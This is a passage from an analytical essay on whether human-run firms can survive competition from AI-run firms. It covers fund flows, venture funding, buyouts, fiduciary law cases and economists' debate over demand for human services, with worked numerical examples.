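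But back-tests are easy to get wrong. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* describes a 2023 study in which algorithms seemed able to pick funds that would beat the market. Two years later, other researchers found a coding error that had let the algorithms use the following month's returns. When they corrected the error, the advantage disappeared.

### Where savers have moved their money

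Many savers have lost patience with human fund managers, but they have moved to index funds rather than AI managers. Investors call an index fund passive because it copies a published list of shares, while an active fund has a manager, human or otherwise, who picks the shares. In the second quarter of 2026, European investors put €89.9 billion into passive share funds and withdrew €17.8 billion from active ones, according to the fund research company Morningstar.

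Cost is a large part of the reason. Morningstar compares active funds with what passive funds earned after fees. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports that just over 40 per cent of American active funds survived and beat passive funds in the year to June 2026, an improvement, but only 25 per cent did so over ten years.

Savers have also been far keener to own AI companies than to let AI choose their investments. In 2025 a single BlackRock fund of AI and technology shares, run by Tony Kim, took in more than $7 billion, according to Morningstar's *2025 Active ETFs on the Move*. That is more than half of what all AI-driven American hedge funds managed a year earlier.

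Fund outflows can close a human-run fund management firm, because its income depends on how much money it manages. Fund flows affect other firms only through the prices of their shares and bonds.

### How an index fund splits new money

A cap-weighted index fund holds each company's shares in proportion to its market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Suppose a stock market has only two companies. Northfield is AI-run and worth £300 million, and Southgate is human-run and worth £100 million. If a saver puts £4 million into an index fund, the fund buys £3 million of Northfield and £1 million of Southgate, which is 1 per cent of each.

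Then Northfield's share price doubles, so the company is worth £600 million. The fund's holding in it is now worth £6 million, or six-sevenths of the fund, and Northfield makes up six-sevenths of the market. The fund's weights still match the market's, so it doesn't need to trade. It has to trade only when savers add or withdraw money, when a company issues or buys back shares, or when a company joins or leaves the index.

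A second saver now puts in £4 million, of which £3.43 million goes to Northfield and £0.57 million to Southgate. Southgate now gets 14p of each new pound, down from 25p, although nobody has decided that it is a worse company. But the fund has bought about 0.57 per cent of each company, so in that sense it favours neither.

The £3.43 million goes to the investors who sold their shares, not to Northfield. A company gets new capital only when it issues shares or borrows. A high share price still helps, because the company needs fewer shares to raise a given sum, pay staff or buy other companies. Suppose Northfield has 100 million shares and wants £30 million. At £3 a share it must issue 10 million, leaving existing owners with 91 per cent of the company. At £6 it issues 5 million, and they keep 95 per cent.

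Southgate can still pay its bills from sales. Index funds cannot close it by putting less of each new pound into its shares, unless it needs to issue shares to survive. Most small human-run firms, such as the accountancy practice, are not listed on a stock exchange and so are not in any index.

### Whether index money inflates the largest companies

American stock index funds grew from $23 billion in 1993 to $8.4 trillion in 2021, when they held about 16 per cent of the stock market, according to a 2022 presentation by Jiang and colleagues. If their buying has pushed up share prices most at the largest companies, those companies can raise capital on better terms than their profits justify.

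Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng (2025), in *Passive investing and the rise of mega-firms*, argue that index funds have raised share prices, especially those of large companies that other investors are already eager to buy. Sceptics who bet against an expensive share can amplify the rise. Suppose a sceptic has borrowed and sold a million Northfield shares at £3, hoping to buy them back for less. A 10 per cent rise would cost her £300,000. If index funds help to push the price to £6, a 10 per cent rise would cost her £600,000. To reduce that risk, she may buy back some of the shares, which pushes the price up further. The whole market can therefore rise even if savers only move money from active funds to index funds.

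The study covers 25 years of flows into ETFs that track the S&P 500, up to the end of 2020. According to Investment News NZ's *Index weight gain flows to fat cat companies study finds*, the largest companies did better than the index in quarters when funds tracking it received a lot of money. In the following quarters, company-specific share volatility rose twice as much for large companies as for smaller ones.

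Two other studies support the idea that flows move prices. In 2021 Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that each extra dollar invested in shares raises the market's total value by about $5, because many institutions keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares and do not sell when prices rise. Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche found that when some investors stop paying attention to prices, others trade more aggressively but make up for only about two-thirds of the change. They estimated that the growth of passive investing over twenty years made demand for individual shares about 11 per cent less responsive to price.

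Large companies may have become more valuable simply because they earned more. The ten largest made up about 40 per cent of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, roughly twice their share a decade earlier, and the profits of companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft grew greatly in between. The index was also heavily concentrated in the early 1960s, before index funds existed. Causation may also partly run the other way, if savers buy index funds after seeing the largest companies do well. Fund flows may still have raised prices, but it is unclear how much of the rise they explain.

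Even a large effect from index fund purchases might matter little to human-run firms at present, because people run the largest companies in the index. If an AI-run firm joined them, index funds would hold it in proportion to a market value that other investors had already set. The funds' purchases might then widen a lead that those investors had created. Savers who didn't want to own AI-run firms would have to leave the index fund unless someone offered a version without them.

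### Venture capital

Venture capital funds buy newly issued shares in young companies, so their money goes to the companies themselves. AI companies received about half of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from about a third in 2024, according to the data company Crunchbase. Much of it went to a few human-run developers of AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure is therefore weak evidence about investment in AI-run firms, though investors do appear to be funding the systems that such firms would rent.

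Venture capital can put a human-run firm out of business by funding a rival's losses. Suppose computing is still expensive, and an AI-run accountancy practice with 300 clients spends £280,000 a year, or £933 per client. A human-run practice spends only £750 per client. The AI-run practice charges £600 and loses £100,000 a year, which an investor could cover for five years with £500,000. The human-run practice has no such investor, so it would close first despite its lower costs.

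An investor would pay to replace a practice's partners with AI only if she believed that computing would become much cheaper, or that the practice could raise its fees once the partners had gone. If she is wrong, she loses her money. A new human-run practice may open, but the partners would not get their old one back.

### Buyouts that put AI into existing firms

Some investors buy human-run service firms and install AI in them. Thrive Capital, an early investor in OpenAI, has backed Crete Professionals Alliance, which buys into American accountancy practices and supplies them with AI tools. In 2025 Crete planned to spend more than $500 million on these deals over two years. The venture capital firm General Catalyst has set aside about $1.5 billion for a similar strategy in industries such as call centres and IT support.

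Suppose the accountancy partners want to retire before any AI-run competitor opens in town. Their practice makes £30,000 a year, and a younger accountant who would run it as they did offers four years' profit, or £120,000. A buyout firm believes that AI could cut costs from £150,000 to £90,000. With the same clients and the same £900 fee, the practice would then make £90,000 a year and be worth £360,000 at the same multiple. The buyout firm offers £200,000 and expects to earn it back in just over two years.

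The partners would probably accept. The practice could then become AI-run without any client having left or chosen an AI supplier, and the clients may not hear about the sale until it is over. A sale leads to the same result faster than losing customers would. Loyal clients don't prevent it, and they make the practice more attractive because the buyout firm can keep charging them the old fee.

The sale alone does not make the practice AI-run, and accountants may well keep running the practices Crete buys. But the buyout firm paid a price that assumed savings it now has to make, and it loses money when an accountant overrules the software. Owners might have hesitated for years before handing over control for the sake of the tools, but a new owner who paid £80,000 more than the other bidder has much less reason to wait.

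Buyouts can also fail. If the firm borrowed £150,000 of the price at 10 per cent, it would pay £15,000 a year in interest. If the AI saved nothing, that would be half of the practice's profit, before any loan repayments. A practice that had been sound under its partners could then close because of the debt. It is still hard for outsiders to judge whether the savings are real, since most of these deals are recent and the buyers seldom publish the accounts of the firms they own.

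The partners could have refused. An owner with no debts and enough clients can turn down every offer, and investors can then close her firm only by funding a competitor that takes her clients. The managers of a company with outside shareholders, or of a pension fund that owns the shares, have less freedom to refuse because they are making decisions about other people's money.

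## Whether fiduciary duty requires handing decisions to AI

Directors run companies with shareholders' money, and pension managers invest workers' retirement savings. Both owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else. If AI systems reliably earned more or made fewer mistakes than human managers, a director who kept people in charge might seem to be indulging a personal preference at shareholders' expense. Some lawyers and software companies now argue that a court could penalise a director for this. If they are right, the law would push firms towards AI even when their owners and customers were happy with the people running them.

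### What company directors owe

The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves, so a director cannot quietly steer a contract to her own firm. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware courts find a breach of care only when directors have been grossly negligent, and most large companies there have a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages even then.

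The business judgment rule gives directors further protection. Judges presume that a board acted on good information and in good faith, and do not ask whether its decision was wise. *Why Didn’t the Cubs Have to Play Night Baseball?*, a book chapter on the rule, lists the exceptions as fraud, illegality, self-dealing, waste of the company's assets and failure to make an informed decision.

Without this rule, directors would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $10 million, for an average gain of $10 million. A director who owns 0.1 per cent of the shares can expect to gain $10,000. If the project fails, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a court will make her repay the whole loss. That risk costs her $50,000 on average, so she votes against the project. The rule removes most of this fear, whether a board lets an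 AI system set prices or refuses to.

### What trustees and pension managers owe

Trustees have less protection. Under the prudent investor rule, which nearly every American state has adopted, a trustee must invest with reasonable care, skill and caution. Judges look at the whole portfolio rather than each investment alone, and expect the trustee to spread risk and keep costs reasonable. A trustee may hire a manager but must choose carefully and keep checking the results.

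The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers most private-sector pension plans in the United States, is stricter. It holds pension managers to the standard of a prudent person who knows the field and makes them personally liable for losses caused by their breaches. A plan cannot waive this liability in advance, as a company's charter can for its directors. Managers must also act solely in the members' interest, which the Supreme Court in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) took to mean the members' financial interest. A pension manager who wants human-run firms to survive therefore cannot accept a lower return to support them.

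Fiduciary duty is the best legal basis for arguing that refusing AI is careless. Suppose a human manager charges a $100 million pension fund 0.6 per cent a year, an AI-run manager charges 0.2 per cent, and both earn 5 per cent before fees. After 25 years the fund would have about $293 million with the human manager and $323 million with the AI. *Tibble v. Edison International* is a precedent for acting on such a gap. Savers sued because their plan offered retail shares in mutual funds when cheaper shares in the same funds were available. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that pension managers must keep reviewing investments after they choose them.

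Two managers are rarely as alike as two share classes of the same fund. AI-driven hedge funds have had no clear advantage over other hedge funds since 2017, and courts judge a pension manager's decision by what she could have known when she made it. The cheapest alternative is usually an index fund, which already gives her a reason to drop an expensive human manager. ERISA also doesn't require her to favour AI-run companies, since a cap-weighted index fund that holds both AI-run and human-run companies would normally satisfy the law.

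### The tugs without radios

Lawyers often cite a 1932 shipping case to show that ignoring new technology can be negligent. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage at the mouth of Delaware Bay around midnight, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The evening weather broadcast had forecast strong winds, but the tugs' only radios belonged to the crews and did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier forecast.

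In *The T. J. Hooper*, Learned Hand (1932) held tugs without reliable radios liable for the loss of their barges, although only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. A reliable radio cost little and could have saved the barges. Hand wrote that common practice usually shows what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" (reprinted for economics students in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*).

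In a 1947 case Hand turned this reasoning into a formula. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an AI tool that checks accounts costs the accountancy partners £20 per client and cuts the chance of a £4,000 tax penalty from 3 to 1 per cent. The tool saves each client £80 on average, which is more than it costs, so by Hand's formula the partners would be negligent not to use it.

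The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, takes a similar view of professionals in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026). A professional can be liable for not using AI if a reasonable member of their profession would have used it, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The Taskforce's example is a solicitor who fails to tell a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents. The statement is not law, though the Taskforce notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements.

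Neither Hand's judgment nor the Taskforce's statement would require the partners to let AI make their decisions. With a radio, each tug's master would have heard about the weather and still chosen whether to shelter. Likewise, the partners could buy the checking tool and still set fees and choose clients themselves. Letting an AI system make those choices would not protect any client from a tax penalty.

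The analogy is weaker still for company directors. Hand applied an ordinary standard of reasonable care to people who had taken charge of other people's barges and coal, while a shareholder who sues a board has to get past the business judgment rule. In Hand's case, the missed forecast also clearly led to the wreck. A shareholder would have to show that an AI system would have chosen better than the board at that company and at that time.

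### The ballpark without lights

A baseball case is closer to the position of a board that refuses AI. By 1966, the Chicago Cubs were the only one of the 20 major league teams that did not play night games at home. The club was losing money, and a shareholder, William Shlensky, blamed the small daytime crowds. Shlensky, who owned two shares according to the Illinois Courts website, sued to make the club install lights. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80 per cent of the club, thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood.

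In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) an Illinois appeal court refused to intervene. The judges thought a director could reasonably worry about the neighbourhood, since it affected both attendance and the value of the ballpark. They added that directors do not have to copy their competitors, even when their company is losing money. Shlensky had also failed to allege that night games had made the other teams more profitable after the extra costs. Better evidence might have helped him, but the court would still have looked for something close to fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

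In company law, a board can be the last in its industry to adopt a new technology without breaching its duty. It is at more risk if it never considers the technology, because the business judgment rule protects decisions and doesn't cover neglect. The law firm Fenwick warns in *AI in the Boardroom* that total inattention to AI could count as a failure to be informed, but adds that courts rarely second-guess strategy unless there was gross negligence. A board that asks for a report on AI, discusses it and records its reasons for saying no has probably done enough.

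### Whether anyone has treated refusal as a breach

As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have treated a board's refusal to use AI as a breach of duty. The claim that one might do so comes mostly from advisers and vendors. Tiano, Rapoport and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Duty of Supervision in the Age of Generative AI* that directors of listed companies who fail to capitalise on generative AI risk personal liability. Nithya Das, the chief legal officer of Diligent, which sells software to boards, answered "Absolutely" when asked whether failing to use AI could breach fiduciary duty (Governance Intelligence, *How activist investors could turn AI use into a governance test*, 2026).

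Other warnings are about how companies manage AI, not whether they use enough of it. The Canadian law firm Lawson Lundell, in *Can a Board of Directors Breach their Duties by Ignoring AI?*, answers "increasingly yes", but it is referring to boards that fail to supervise the AI their companies use. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports on a lawsuit against Alphabet's directors, which alleges that the company trained its AI unlawfully.

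Even when a board fails to supervise a company, Delaware courts hold it liable only if shareholders show that it made no good-faith attempt to monitor the company or knowingly ignored clear warnings. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed such a claim over the panel that blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight in 2024, because Boeing's board had set up reporting systems and used its judgment about the risks, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. If shareholders could not win that case, they are unlikely to win one against a board that studied an AI system and declined to buy it.

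The law could still change. Judges defer to directors partly because directors have to decide with limited information, and *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an argument that better tools may change what the duty requires of them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin expects that as AI literacy spreads among directors, Australian courts may come to expect it of any reasonable director. Such a change would probably affect pension managers before directors, because ERISA compares pension managers with experts in their field. If most experts came to rely on AI, a manager who ignored it would have to explain why.

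### When relying on AI is the breach

Judges and lawyers have so far been more concerned about directors who rely on AI too much. The first Australian decision to consider AI in the boardroom was *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case the companies regulator brought against directors and officers of the casino group Star Entertainment. Justice Lee saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI to help with board papers, according to the New Zealand Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026). But AI cannot replace a director's independent judgment (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, *The role of AI in corporate governance*, 2026).

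In South Africa, directors who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule, according to a legal consultancy cited in *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026). Two Italian professors want European law to go further and make directors liable if they cannot show that they understood and documented AI's part in a decision (Hinks, 2026, *Directors ‘should be liable’ for AI boardroom use*).

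Delaware law also gives directors a reason to prefer human advice. A statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with care. It describes the expert as a "person". A director who relied on an AI forecast that the finance director had checked and presented would probably be protected, but one who relied on a forecast obtained directly from a chatbot might not be.

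The wholesaler's directors in year 7, who approve every proposal without understanding it, are therefore on weaker legal ground than a board that studied the AI system and rejected it. But shareholders seldom sue when a company is making money, so the directors' approval is unlikely to be challenged if the system chooses well. The legal risk of relying on AI would then shrink as AI improved.

### What controlling owners may do

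Owners who care about something besides profit have more freedom than directors of a company with many shareholders, but that freedom has limits. The best-known case concerns craigslist, a classified advertising website that charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned 71.6 per cent of the company and ran it largely as a community service. eBay had bought the other 28.4 per cent in 2004 in a $32 million deal that paid the two men $8 million each.

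eBay launched a competing site in 2007. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a plan that made it hard for eBay to sell its shares as one block, and with a share issue that cut its stake to 24.9 per cent. They defended the plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs.

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge, Chandler (2010), struck down both measures. He admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but ruled that because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted eBay's money, they could not defend a policy that openly rejected maximising the company's value for its shareholders.

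The judgment did not force craigslist to charge for more of its listings. Chandler noted that the two men could preserve their way of doing business as long as they held a majority. He also wrote that when the business judgment rule applies, courts will not question a rational belief that higher pay or a particular culture eventually benefits shareholders. A controlling founder who keeps people in charge because she thinks customers trust them is therefore fairly safe. She is at more legal risk if she tells minority shareholders that AI would earn them more and that she does not care, especially if she also restricts their rights. A founder who owns all the shares has no other shareholders who could object.

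Founders who want outside investors can set up a benefit corporation, which Delaware has allowed since 2013. Its charter names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Keeping commercial decisions in human hands could probably count as such a benefit, although shareholders could later vote to remove it from the charter. According to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence* (Ahern, 2026), ordinary companies in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India also have some room to consider their employees.

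### Takeovers, activists and pay

Shareholders who think a board is wrong usually have better options than a lawsuit. The Wrigley family sold the Cubs to the Tribune Company in 1981, and the new owner installed stadium lights in 1988 after a long argument with the city.

Suppose a human-run company is worth £800 million and a bidder believes that AI could make it worth £1 billion. The bidder offers £900 million, so the shareholders would gain £100 million by accepting. In Britain the board generally cannot block the bid without the shareholders' consent. A Delaware board can resist for longer, but once it decides to sell the company for cash, it must seek the best price reasonably available, under the *Revlon* decision of 1986. It could not accept £850 million from another buyer instead because that buyer promised to keep people in charge. The accountancy partners could have accepted the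 lower offer because they would have been giving up their own money.

Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for changes, do not need to prove a breach of duty either. The investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with about 0.02 per cent of the shares, because large index fund companies voted for its candidates. An activist could use the same method against a board that was slow to adopt AI. According to Governance Intelligence, Das expects activists to examine boards' use of AI as closely as they examine cyber-security.

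Pay affects a chief executive more directly than any of these threats. If she holds £10 million of her company's shares and AI would raise their price by an eighth, refusing it costs her £1.25 million, while her chance of having to pay damages for refusing is close to zero. She may still refuse if the AI system would take over her own job. Boards already deal with a similar conflict in takeovers by promising executives large payments if they lose their jobs, and they could make the same promise to executives replaced by AI.

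## What people will still pay other people to provide

As machines have made some things cheap, people have spent more of their income on things that machines could not make, and some economists expect AI to have the same effect. If they are right, people will still have plenty of work, but that may not keep human-run firms open, because an AI-run hospital can employ nurses too. An executive replaced by an AI system may do better to retrain as a nurse than to look for another company to run.

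### Cost disease in numbers

The economist William Baumol explained cost disease in the 1960s. Suppose a chair and a haircut each take one hour of work, all workers earn the same wage, and prices cover only wages. People buy equal numbers of each, so haircuts take half their spending. Then machines cut the time needed for a chair to a tenth of an hour. A haircut still takes an hour, and hairdressers' wages have to keep up with chair makers' or nobody will cut hair. If people still buy equal numbers of each, a chair and a haircut together take 1.1 hours of work, 1 of which is the haircut, so haircuts now take 91 per cent of spending.

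Nobody is poorer, because two hours' pay used to buy one chair and one haircut and now buys about 1.8 of each. Haircuts look expensive only because each costs as much as ten chairs.

The 91 per cent figure holds only if people buy chairs and haircuts in equal numbers. If they kept spending half their money on each, haircuts would stay at 50 per cent of spending and people would buy ten chairs for every haircut. If they bought clippers and cut their own hair, the share spent on haircuts would fall. So the share of spending that goes to human services depends on what people want as they get richer, as well as on which prices fall.

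Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to separate these influences. A price effect occurs when people change what they buy because chairs have become cheaper relative to haircuts. An income effect occurs when cheaper chairs leave people with spare money and they choose to spend it on haircuts. Using data from 39 countries since the Second World War, the economists estimate that income effects account for over 73 per cent of the movement of jobs between agriculture, manufacturing and services that their model predicts within countries. Timo Boppart, using a different model and only American data, found that the two effects mattered about equally.

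Even the higher estimate is weak evidence about AI, because "services" in these data covers everything from banking to haircuts, and until recently people had to provide nearly all of it. The data therefore can't show whether buyers wanted a person to provide the service or just wanted the service. Many taxi riders in San Francisco, for example, pay extra for a ride without a driver.

### Goods people want because others lack them

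Demand for food levels off because a person can eat only so much. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, which people value partly because others cannot have them, and for which demand does not level off in this way.

Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses on a quiet lake, and each would pay up to a fifth of its wealth for one. If every family's wealth doubles, every bid doubles, and the same ten families get the houses at twice the price. Building ninety more houses would not give the other families what they want, because the lake would no longer be quiet.

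Alex Imas, who co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, has studied this kind of demand in the laboratory. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a good when they learned that others were barred from buying it, although the good was the same, the buyers were anonymous and the experimenters chose at random whom to exclude. The two experiments had almost 400 participants, according to Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies*.

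A positional good need not involve human work, since a firm could sell a single copy of a watch that AI designed and robots built. Imas and Graelin Mandel therefore tested whether exclusivity is worth more when a person made the product. They had people bid for art prints, and varied how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints and 21 per cent to the value of AI-made ones. Imas thinks buyers see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

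He described the result differently in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the number of copies made no difference to the price of AI art. He may have been simplifying, or describing another version of the experiment. In both accounts, exclusivity raised the price of human work more than that of AI work. A firm that hopes to sell limited editions without artists would need to know whether exclusivity raises the price of AI work at all.

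Imas also told Patel that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. Someone who sells thousands of copies of one design may therefore get little protection from being human. That could help explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for human designers among buyers of computer games, which anyone can copy.

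### Imas's relational sector

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas combines these ideas to forecast growth in what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that buyers value partly because a person was involved. He expects AI to make ordinary goods cheap, which leaves people with more money to spend. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on human attention and on things others lack. Cost disease then raises the sector's share further, because its work is hard to automate or loses its value when automated.

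Imas is thinking more of nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters than of artists. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. The best-off fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the worst-off fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also points out that farming's share of American workers has fallen from about 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now without leaving the rest unemployed.

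His opening example is Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. But the company also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, which may be why customers returned.

Many jobs could become more relational without disappearing. A doctor fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and talks to patients. If AI handled the forms and calls, and patients would still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, Imas would count the remaining work as a relational job. He acknowledges that nobody has measured how much more people would pay for a human, or in which jobs, and wants researchers to collect the data.

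Imas accepts that the share of national income paid as wages may fall, and he thinks his argument fits rich countries better than poor ones that make goods for export.

### Trammell's doubts

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, takes the hopeful case seriously before rejecting it. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, he shows that even a mild taste for human services could in theory dominate the economy. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

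10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods she consumes and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 points and human services at most 1. But each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and prices reflect what one more unit would add. If L stays at 1 while machines become more productive, the formula implies these shares of spending:

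| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, she has so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to her, so she spends nearly all her money on what other people provide.

Trammell doubts that people will end up spending most of their money on services provided by other people, mainly because inventors keep adding new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending, because people now buy new goods such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as rival drinks multiplied. AI could invent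 new products faster than people have.

Human services also take up the buyer's time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, she might refuse an evening at a play even if it were free. The rich could also bid for scarce things other than human work. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP and arts, entertainment and recreation 1.1 per cent, so a future boom in spending on scarce things could just as well go to minerals or natural beaches. Rich people can also compete for status by owning the most impressive companies, which need not employ anyone.

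Imas replies that industrial goods displaced craftsmen when most households were too poor to pay extra, and that spending may shift back once basic goods cost little. Trammell answers in the comments on Imas's essay that people are already hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. He also objects to using today's billionaires as a guide to future spending. A rich man in medieval England spent heavily on servants, but someone equally rich today has many other things to spend on.

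Trammell is persuasive about singers but less so about nurses and teachers. He concedes that machines have not yet replaced people in haircutting, nursing and teaching, but he thinks this is because machines can't do the work. If he is right, demand for human nurses could fall once machines can nurse well, whereas Imas's view implies that many patients would still pay for a person. Past spending can't show who is right because patients have never been able to choose a machine that nurses well.

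A smaller share of spending on human services need not mean less work for people. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell from 30 to 5 per cent, spending on those services would still rise by two-thirds.

### Who would have the money to buy

Patel also said in the interview that the human sector loses money when people buy from machines, because machines don't buy anything from people. Suppose that people who earn their living by serving others spend 40p of each pound on human services and 60p on machine-made goods. If the owners of AI firms spend £100 million on human services, the workers they pay spend £40 million of it on other people's services, those people spend £16 million, and so on, for a total of about £167 million. If the owners halve their spending, the total halves too, unless workers draw on savings or the government gives them money.

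Owners of capital may prefer to reinvest. Patel noted that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth stays in Meta's shares, although he could spend more of it on dancers and trainers. Trammell thinks people who always want more capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, in which case their tastes would matter more than everyone else's. Imas expects most rich people to invest less if returns fall and to want admiration, which means spending money on or among other people.

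Imas said in an interview for *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that his hopeful outcome depends on workers having time to move into the new jobs. If millions lose their wages first, they cannot afford one another's services while they retrain.

### Faked human work

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. Even if they meant it, they could act on it only if they knew which work a person had made. Researchers at Columbia Business School showed people images by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol alongside AI imitations, and found that participants generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who love AI-generated art tend to think a person made it. Sellers of AI-generated work therefore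 have a reason to claim that a person made it.

De Cooman (2023), in *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market*, argues that selling AI pictures as human work would lower the price of honest work. Suppose a buyer would pay £200 for a picture she knew a person had painted and £80 for an AI picture. If half the pictures sold as human are fakes and she cannot tell which, a picture sold as human is worth £140 to her on average. A painter who needs £150 then stops selling, which raises the proportion of fakes and lowers the price again. In time, only the fakes may be left, selling for £80 each.

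Certificates of human work could let buyers know what they are getting, if someone checked them. An article from Purdue University suggests that copyright could serve as one if it were granted only to work with enough human input. De Cooman warns that a rule with only two categories would not work, since artists use machines to different degrees.

Many buyers may not look for a certificate that a person made what they are buying. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for images. Typical customers were bloggers who wanted a picture for an article or businesses that needed one for a pamphlet, and they had little reason to care who made it. The sample included 62,000 producers, most of them individuals or small firms, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The school quotes Goldberg as calling the risk of AI squeezing people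 out of such markets a real policy concern.

Waiters and nurses are in a better position because their customers can see them. No robot yet passes for a person across a table.

### Human staff in AI-run firms

Customers who want to be served by people could still choose a café managed by AI, since they seldom see the manager. Suppose a café sells 60,000 coffees a year and spends £90,000 on baristas, £36,000 on a human manager and £75,000 on everything else, or £3.35 per coffee. If an AI system could do the manager's job for £6,000, the cost would fall to £2.85, and customers could be served by the same baristas for 50p less. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has human baristas and an AI manager, though its AI is not yet cheap enough or good enough for the café to make money.

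Demand for human service may even lead the owner to replace the manager with AI sooner. If wages tripled because of cost disease while the AI's price stayed the same, a human manager would cost £102,000 a year more than the AI system, or £1.70 a cup. The baristas would be worth their higher pay as long as customers would pay for human service, but the manager would not be worth the extra cost. The owner would automate everything customers can't see and spend some of the savings on more staff to serve them.

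An AI-run firm could reach the same decision as Starbucks by noticing that sales rose with more baristas. An AI-run clinic could employ a doctor to talk to patients while the system decided which services to offer, what to charge and how many doctors to hire. Even if Imas is right about all 50 million jobs, AI systems could manage all of those workers.

### Where customers need a person in charge

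Some customers pay for a particular person's decisions. A songwriter's fans want the songs she chose to write, so she still decides what her business makes, even if she delegates everything else. An AI-run record label could set her ticket prices and tour dates, but she could leave and take her fans with her. Potters, novelists and chefs who own their restaurants are in a similar position.

Others want someone who can make an exception and take responsibility for it. A bereaved family may value a funeral director who can waive a fee, and parents often choose a school partly for its head. An AI-run firm could give its staff some discretion, but if an employee could set prices, change the service and choose her colleagues, her branch would in practice be human-run. Imas notes that clients also need someone to hold responsible, and that licensing rules keep people in professions such as law.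 Trammell expects such rules to be temporary.

Members of clubs, congregations and co-operatives may join partly to run things together, and an AI manager would take that away. They could turn down quite a large cut in fees to keep running things themselves, because the people who would save money are also the ones who would lose control.

Family ownership does not ensure that people run a firm. A "family-run" brewery could let an AI system choose its beers and prices while the family collected the profit and appeared on the label. Buyers might not learn who makes the decisions by tasting the beer or visiting the brewery, so a certificate for human-run firms would have to rely on the firm's records of who decided what. Checking those records would be harder than checking whether a person had painted a picture.

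Most of the firms that need a person in charge are likely to be small. A therapist who sees 25 clients a week has almost no room to grow, but rivals can't copy her, so market selection has little effect on her. If she hires ten other therapists, most clients will deal with them, and her own work will become management that an AI system could do. Human-run firms could therefore be very numerous but make only a small share of total sales.

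Even these firms need to find customers. An AI-run booking service could decide which therapists new clients see first and what fees to suggest, much as ride-hailing apps set fares for drivers. A therapist who got all her clients this way would risk her place in the listings if she refused a suggested fee. She would still own her practice and do all its work, but she would no longer make its main commercial decisions.

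## Whether buyers' wants are their own

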